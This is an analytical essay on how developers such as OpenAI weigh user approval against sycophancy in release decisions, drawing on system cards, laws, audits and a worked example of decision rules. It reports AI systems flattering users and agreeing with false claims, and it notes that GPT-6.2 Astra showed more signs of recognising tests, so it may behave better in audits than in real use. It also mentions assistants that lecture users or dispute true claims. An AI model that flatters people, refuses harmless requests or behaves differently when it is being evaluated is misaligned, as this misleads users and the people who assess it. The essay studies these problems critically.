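Time is a bigger problem, because at GPT-4o's pace a developer has about ten weeks between major updates. Three weeks of use and a follow-up four weeks later would take seven of those weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. Engineers may also keep changing the candidate during the trial and end up releasing a version they didn't test. A developer could save full trials for major changes in a model's personality or training, and begin a limited rollout after three weeks while still following the participants.

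More participants drop out of longer trials. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, but only 439 (37.1%) completed a second survey about a year later. Statistical adjustments can help, but they depend on assumptions about why the others left. If people who fell out with their friends were less likely to answer, the results would make the assistant look better than it was.

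## How much should ratings count in a release decision?

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how it will affect users' friendships. The developer has ratings, some automated tests and perhaps a few weeks of trial results, and these can conflict. The weight it gives to ratings depends partly on the evidence and partly on the moral question of whether a company may withhold a model that adults like because it thinks the model is bad for them.

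### What can stop a launch today?

In some risk areas, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and released them with safeguards suited to each.

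OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable limit for sycophancy. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company hadn't disclosed which benchmarks it uses in release decisions, and asked what threshold the April update had to meet. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists sycophancy scores of 0.052 for the new default model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). That is a large improvement, but the card doesn't list a score that would have stopped the launch.

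Two months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI said it would include both in its baseline safety testing for future releases. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a ChatGPT update that it says reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

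In these tests, a language model checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the prompts around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The tests are therefore better for comparing two versions than for setting a maximum failure rate, because a 10% failure rate on these prompts could correspond to one bad answer in a thousand ordinary conversations or one in a million.

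They also miss much of what matters here. The man who left his friend waiting with a van isn't delusional or attached to ChatGPT, and an answer telling him she is overreacting probably doesn't break any policy.

More recent system cards give sycophancy little prominence. The safety, health and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for simulated mental health conversations, hallucinations in cases that users flagged, and several kinds of deception, but none for sycophancy or emotional reliance. OpenAI may have tested for both under a broader heading, such as "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews the November card's main findings, which cover subjects such as cybersecurity, self-improvement and monitoring, but not flattery.

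A newer test comes closer to everyday advice. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts, and gives difficult relationships and everyday stress as examples of what people bring to ChatGPT. It notes that most earlier tests focused on emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update, gives MentalHealthBench its own heading.

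Among other developers, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5's sycophancy with its predecessor's, and Google DeepMind set alert thresholds for Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people when told to. These thresholds are a useful precedent, but a model could stay well below them and still agree with users who are wrong.

OpenAI has also begun work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star" and applies them to training runs for the company's most advanced models. In November, OpenAI described its wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another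 before public release. OpenAI can withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

The dangers described in that report are mainly escape from containment, cyberattacks, biological weapons and theft of the model. Staff try each model in their daily work before its public release, and their findings inform the release decision. They might notice excessive praise for their code, but they are less likely to ask a work tool for personal advice, such as whether they owe a friend an apology.

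### What does OpenAI say it is optimising for?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment. But it still treated daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

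The same statement also included a commitment that if someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving them an answer. This commitment is easier to test, because a developer could count before release how often a model gives a verdict and how often it asks about things the user left out.

OpenAI doesn't always choose the most likeable model. When it launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, Altman said the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback on the Astra version, and himself finds it very intelligent but bad at working out what users want. This is one commentator's impression, not a survey, but it illustrates how users can notice a fault that tests for cyberattacks and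 biological weapons would miss.

Altman said OpenAI would make this a priority for upcoming releases. That is a reasonable response to the complaints, but it is also a reason to watch for unwarranted agreement, since making a model agree more is an easy way to make it nicer to work with.

### Does the law require tests for flattery?

Laws on the most advanced AI models mostly target disasters. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

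Harm from bad personal advice would rarely meet that definition, however common it was. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If an update led one user in 10,000 to lose a friend, about 100,000 friendships would end, but no single incident would be large enough to meet the definition.

The framework also covers "harmful manipulation", described as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that flatters people because they rewarded it for doing so doesn't fit that description well. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no capability tiers for it, though it has set them for cyberattacks and weapons. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had already removed "mass manipulation" in April 2025 from the risks it assesses before release.

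OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This makes sense for influence operations, because the danger depends on who uses the model and for what. The argument is much less convincing for unwarranted agreement, which developers can measure with fixed prompts before release.

Laws on companion chatbots are more relevant to this problem but mostly address emergencies. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell people in certain circumstances that they are talking to an AI. California adds protections for minors, including reminders to take breaks. None of these requirements prevents a chatbot from taking the user's side in every quarrel.

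In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release, and to let independent evaluators examine models and publish the results without the company's approval. A letter doesn't create a legal duty, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, which could eventually lead to a court ruling or settlement that sets a standard.

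### Should regulators require audits?

Cheng and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a distinct category of harm that no law currently regulates. They suggest that regulators could require pre-release behavioural audits that measure how often a model is sycophantic and whether it could reinforce people's harmful views of themselves. They don't expect competition to solve the problem, because users preferred the affirming model.

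A less intrusive option would be to warn users. Cheng and colleagues favour this too, but one of their experiments gives some reason to doubt it would be enough. People who thought an AI had written the reply rated its quality lower, and trusted its morals about one point less on a seven-point scale, than people who thought a human had written it. Yet the reply influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. The label only identified the source of the reply, however, and a warning that the assistant tends to take the user's side might work better.

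Audits have problems too, starting with the choice of measure. Cheng's endorsement rate counts only answers that clearly approve or disapprove, so an audit based on it would reward evasiveness. Suppose a model gives 25 approving answers, 4 disapproving ones and 71 unclear ones. Its endorsement rate is 25/29, or 86%. If the developer trains it to be vague in 20 of the approving answers, the rate falls to 5/9, or 56%, although the model doesn't challenge anyone more often. Users might still take the vague answers as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found people often did with "neutral" replies.

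It is also hard to agree on when a model should disagree with users. Agreement is fairly easy for factual errors, but norms about family duty or plain speaking differ between countries. A government that decided when a chatbot must tell citizens they are in the wrong would have considerable influence over private conversations, and in the United States it would probably face a free speech challenge.

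Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring developers to publish results rather than meet a pass mark. They could also use two-sided tests, which don't require anyone to decide who was right. Such an audit still wouldn't measure harm, and models may behave better in an audit than in use. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

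Outside audits of chatbot behaviour are at least practical. Transluce's *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several developers. OpenAI and Anthropic shared anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots about mental health. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare the consumer apps with the APIs that evaluators usually test. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with ambiguous ones, such as role-play about suicide.

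Transluce tested models that were already public and relied on the developers' cooperation. An audit before release would need access to unfinished models and have to fit into a schedule of frequent updates. OpenAI has endorsed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, so it isn't opposed to outside scrutiny in principle. But assessors could still leave out flattery.

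### The case for letting users decide

Adults can choose an encouraging friend over a candid one, or a kind doctor over a brusque one, without having to prove that the choice improves their character. Someone who wants an assistant to be on their side after a bad day is making the same kind of choice. If the assistant makes them feel understood, that is a benefit in itself, even if a wellbeing questionnaire shows no change a month later.

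The evidence of harm is also too weak to justify overriding many such choices. The largest effects come from comparisons with an assistant that was told to condemn people. In the economic experiments, people who used the ordinary chatbot made fewer errors and less extreme decisions than people who used no chatbot. A company that withholds a popular model takes away something many people enjoy to prevent a harm that researchers haven't clearly measured.

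Developers' ideas of good judgement are open to dispute too. Reasonable people with different values disagree about whether a daughter should refuse to cook for her aunt, or a son should stop speaking to his father. The staff who write an assistant's rules are a small group with similar educations, and their employer has its own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. Those interests can make an assistant too cautious as easily as commercial pressure can make it too agreeable. Users therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a company says it is protecting them from their own preferences.

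Ratings give users some power against a developer that mistakes its own taste for the public's interest. Users can mark an assistant down for lecturing them, refusing harmless requests or correcting them when they are right. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred answers that didn't dispute a valid claim. An expert reviewer who values firmness could easily miss how irritating such corrections are.

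These arguments are strongest when users know what they are choosing, have alternatives and bear most of the consequences. They justify a good deal of freedom over warmth, humour and length. They are weaker when a user wrongly thinks an answer is impartial, because giving flattery to someone who wants a fair verdict doesn't respect their choice. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming reply influenced people more when they considered its source objective.

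In an August 2026 update, OpenAI describes stricter limits for users it believes may be under 18 than for adults, including on emotional reliance. The argument from adult autonomy doesn't apply to minors, so a developer can reasonably give their satisfaction less weight.

### What did the protests over GPT-4o show?

OpenAI faced this conflict in public in August 2025. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. Many users protested. Some had built work habits around GPT-4o or preferred it for creative writing, while others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for them.

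The protesters' opinions deserve more weight than a typical thumbs-up. Many of them had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it with its replacement, so if users can make an informed choice between two assistants, these users probably could. They also cared enough to complain publicly and, in some cases, to pay for access.

But users had reasons to protest other than wanting a more agreeable model. GPT-5's launch went badly, and Altman said a fault in the system for choosing between models had made it seem "way dumber" on the first day. OpenAI had also taken GPT-4o away without warning, which would have annoyed people however good the replacement was. And people's distress at losing an assistant doesn't show that it was good for them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew sadder about ending conversations with the friendly models even as they found them less engaging.

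OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the earlier feedback had led it to improve its newer models' personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. The 0.1% figure understates demand, because most users had no access to GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying subscribers, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. That is still a small minority, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so it amounts to hundreds of thousands of people.

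The protests were about taking a model away from people who wanted it, which is a different decision from making that model the default for everyone. In August 2025, OpenAI compromised by keeping GPT-5 as the default and letting people who preferred GPT-4o pay to select it. Respect for users' choices is a good reason to offer a warm assistant as an option, but a weaker reason to give it to people who never asked for it.

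Offering the warm version as an option has its own risk, since the people most drawn to a very agreeable assistant may be those it could harm most. Suppose that 1% of users are especially vulnerable, and that 10% of them choose the warm version, compared with 2% of everyone else. Vulnerable people then make up almost 5% of its users (0.10 / (0.10 + 1.98)). The option would expose far fewer vulnerable people than making the warm version the default, but the developer would need to more closely monitor those who chose it.

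### Would users still want it if they knew more?

The main reply to the argument for deference is that a person's choice at one moment may conflict with what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts. Altman made a similar distinction a few days after the GPT-5 launch. He wrote that he would be proud if people relied on ChatGPT a lot and became more satisfied with their lives over the years, but that it would be bad if they felt better after talking to it while it nudged them, without their knowledge, away from their longer-term wellbeing, however they define it.

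This standard respects autonomy because the user still decides what counts as a good life. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users who regretted sending messages drafted by Claude were judging the advice by their own values. A developer can try to prevent such regrets without imposing its own view of how people should treat their friends.

It can be abused, though, because a company could justify almost anything by claiming that users would agree if they were better informed. To guard against this, a developer should give real people the missing information and ask them to choose. It could show the man with the van how two assistants answered him, and then how each one answered his friend when she described the same afternoon. If the warmer assistant told both of them that they had done nothing wrong, he may decide that its opinion isn't worth much. If he still prefers that assistant, his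 choice is much better evidence than his original thumbs-up or later approval given without that information.

Harm to other people is a separate objection, which the user's informed consent doesn't resolve. The friend is also harmed if the man never apologises, and she had no say in which assistant he used. But a developer can't be responsible for every apology that nobody makes, since people are free to be unrepentant, and their friends and relatives often take their side without hearing the other person.

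The objection is much stronger when an assistant encourages someone to deceive or harass another person. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' example, a tenant plans a campaign of fake reviews. The tenant may be delighted with an assistant that supports the plan, but that satisfaction is no reason to release the assistant. The number of people affected also matters, because a single update can change the advice given in millions of quarrels, far more than a biased friend could influence.

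### Three rules for one candidate

An invented example shows how these considerations could affect a decision. Suppose a developer compares a warmer candidate model with its current one. It measures approval in an A/B test, tests offline when each model agrees with true and false claims, and counts conversations with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. The last column shows a later revision trained to challenge users more.

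| Measure | Current model | Candidate | Blunt revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that are thumbs-up | 80% | 83% | 79% |
| Agrees with false claims | 15% | 24% | 5% |
| Disputes true claims | 6% | 4% | 20% |
| Severe conversations per 100,000 | 76 | 110 | 70 |

If the developer releases whichever version has the highest rating, it will release the candidate. This rule is simple and leaves a company little room to impose its own taste. It works well when the versions differ mainly in usefulness. Here, though, it selects the version that agrees with false claims most often and has the most severe conversations, because the decision depends only on ratings.

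A weighted sum takes more into account. The developer could calculate

score = change in approval − w × change in agreement with false claims − v × change in disputes of true claims,

with every change in percentage points, and release a version that scores above zero. If w and v are both 0.4, the candidate scores 3 − 3.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, and the developer releases it. If w is 0.5, it scores −0.7, and the developer doesn't. Nobody has measured these weights well enough to choose between 0.4 and 0.5, so a manager who wants to launch can find a defensible weight that allows it.

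Severe conversations are so rare that they barely affect the sum unless weighted very heavily. The candidate adds 34 per 100,000, or 0.034 percentage points. At a weight of 1, this would reduce its score from 0.2 to about 0.17. At a weight of 100, it would subtract 3.4 points and prevent the launch. But that weight also magnifies chance variation. With 100,000 conversations per model, the margin of error on the 34 extra cases is about 27, which would move the score by 2.7 points either way.

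The third rule sets a minimum for approval and separate limits for the faults. For example, the developer might release a version only if:

- its approval is no more than 2 points below the current model's;
- it agrees with no more than 20% of false claims, and with no more than 2 points more of them than the current model does;
- its rate of severe conversations is no more than 20% above the current model's.

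The candidate fails because it agrees with 24% of false claims and has 45% more severe conversations. Its extra 3 points of approval can't make up for either. Ratings still matter under this rule because the developer can use them to reject a model that people dislike and to choose among versions that pass.

However, the blunt revision also passes, although it disputes one in five true claims. Suppose that 70 of every 100 claims users make are true and 30 are false. The current model mishandles 8.7 of them, accepting 4.5 false claims and disputing 4.2 true ones. The candidate mishandles 10. The blunt revision, which the developer made to reduce flattery, mishandles 15.5, the most of the three.

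The approval minimum doesn't prevent this if such claims are uncommon. If they come up in one conversation in ten, the blunt revision needlessly contradicts a user in about one more conversation per hundred than the current model. Even if every such user switches from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, approval falls by only about one percentage point. The rule therefore needs another limit, on disputes of true claims. Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic but slightly more discouraging suggests that this problem could arise in practice. A weighted sum has the same weakness if the developer leaves out the term for disputes. With w at 0.4, the blunt revision would then score +3.

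A minimum based on the current model's approval can also preserve flattery. If the candidate were already in service, with 83% approval, the minimum for its successor would be 81%, and the developer couldn't replace it with the more honest model at 80%. OpenAI could have faced this problem when it replaced GPT-4o. One solution is to apply the minimum only to conversations where the user made no false claim. A fall in approval there is a better sign that the new model is unpleasant or less useful, rather than just less willing to agree with mistakes.

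Limits set relative to the current model can also loosen over time. If each of five updates adds 2 percentage points of unwarranted agreement, the rate rises from 15% to 25% even though no single update breaks the relative limit. The fixed limit of 20% would block the third update, which would bring the rate to 21%.

The developer also has to decide what to do when a result is inconclusive. If it requires evidence that unwarranted agreement hasn't risen by more than 2 points, a small test will reject good models. With 1,000 separate prompts per model, the margin of error is about 3 points, so even a version identical to the current model would usually fail. With about 5,000, an identical version would pass 80% of the time. Running both models on the same prompts would reduce the number needed. A test of this size is practical when it is automated, but applying the same standard to severe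 conversations would take hundreds of thousands of conversations. The developer may therefore have to block a release over severe conversations only when there is clear evidence that they have increased.

Fixed limits can also block a worthwhile improvement. Suppose a new version makes half as many serious medical errors but agrees with false claims 3 percentage points more often. Many people would accept that trade, and a weighted sum could allow it, but the limits wouldn't. The developer could permit exceptions if a senior executive signs a public explanation of what users gain and lose. It would have to grant them sparingly, because a launch team with good ratings will often believe its model deserves one, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.
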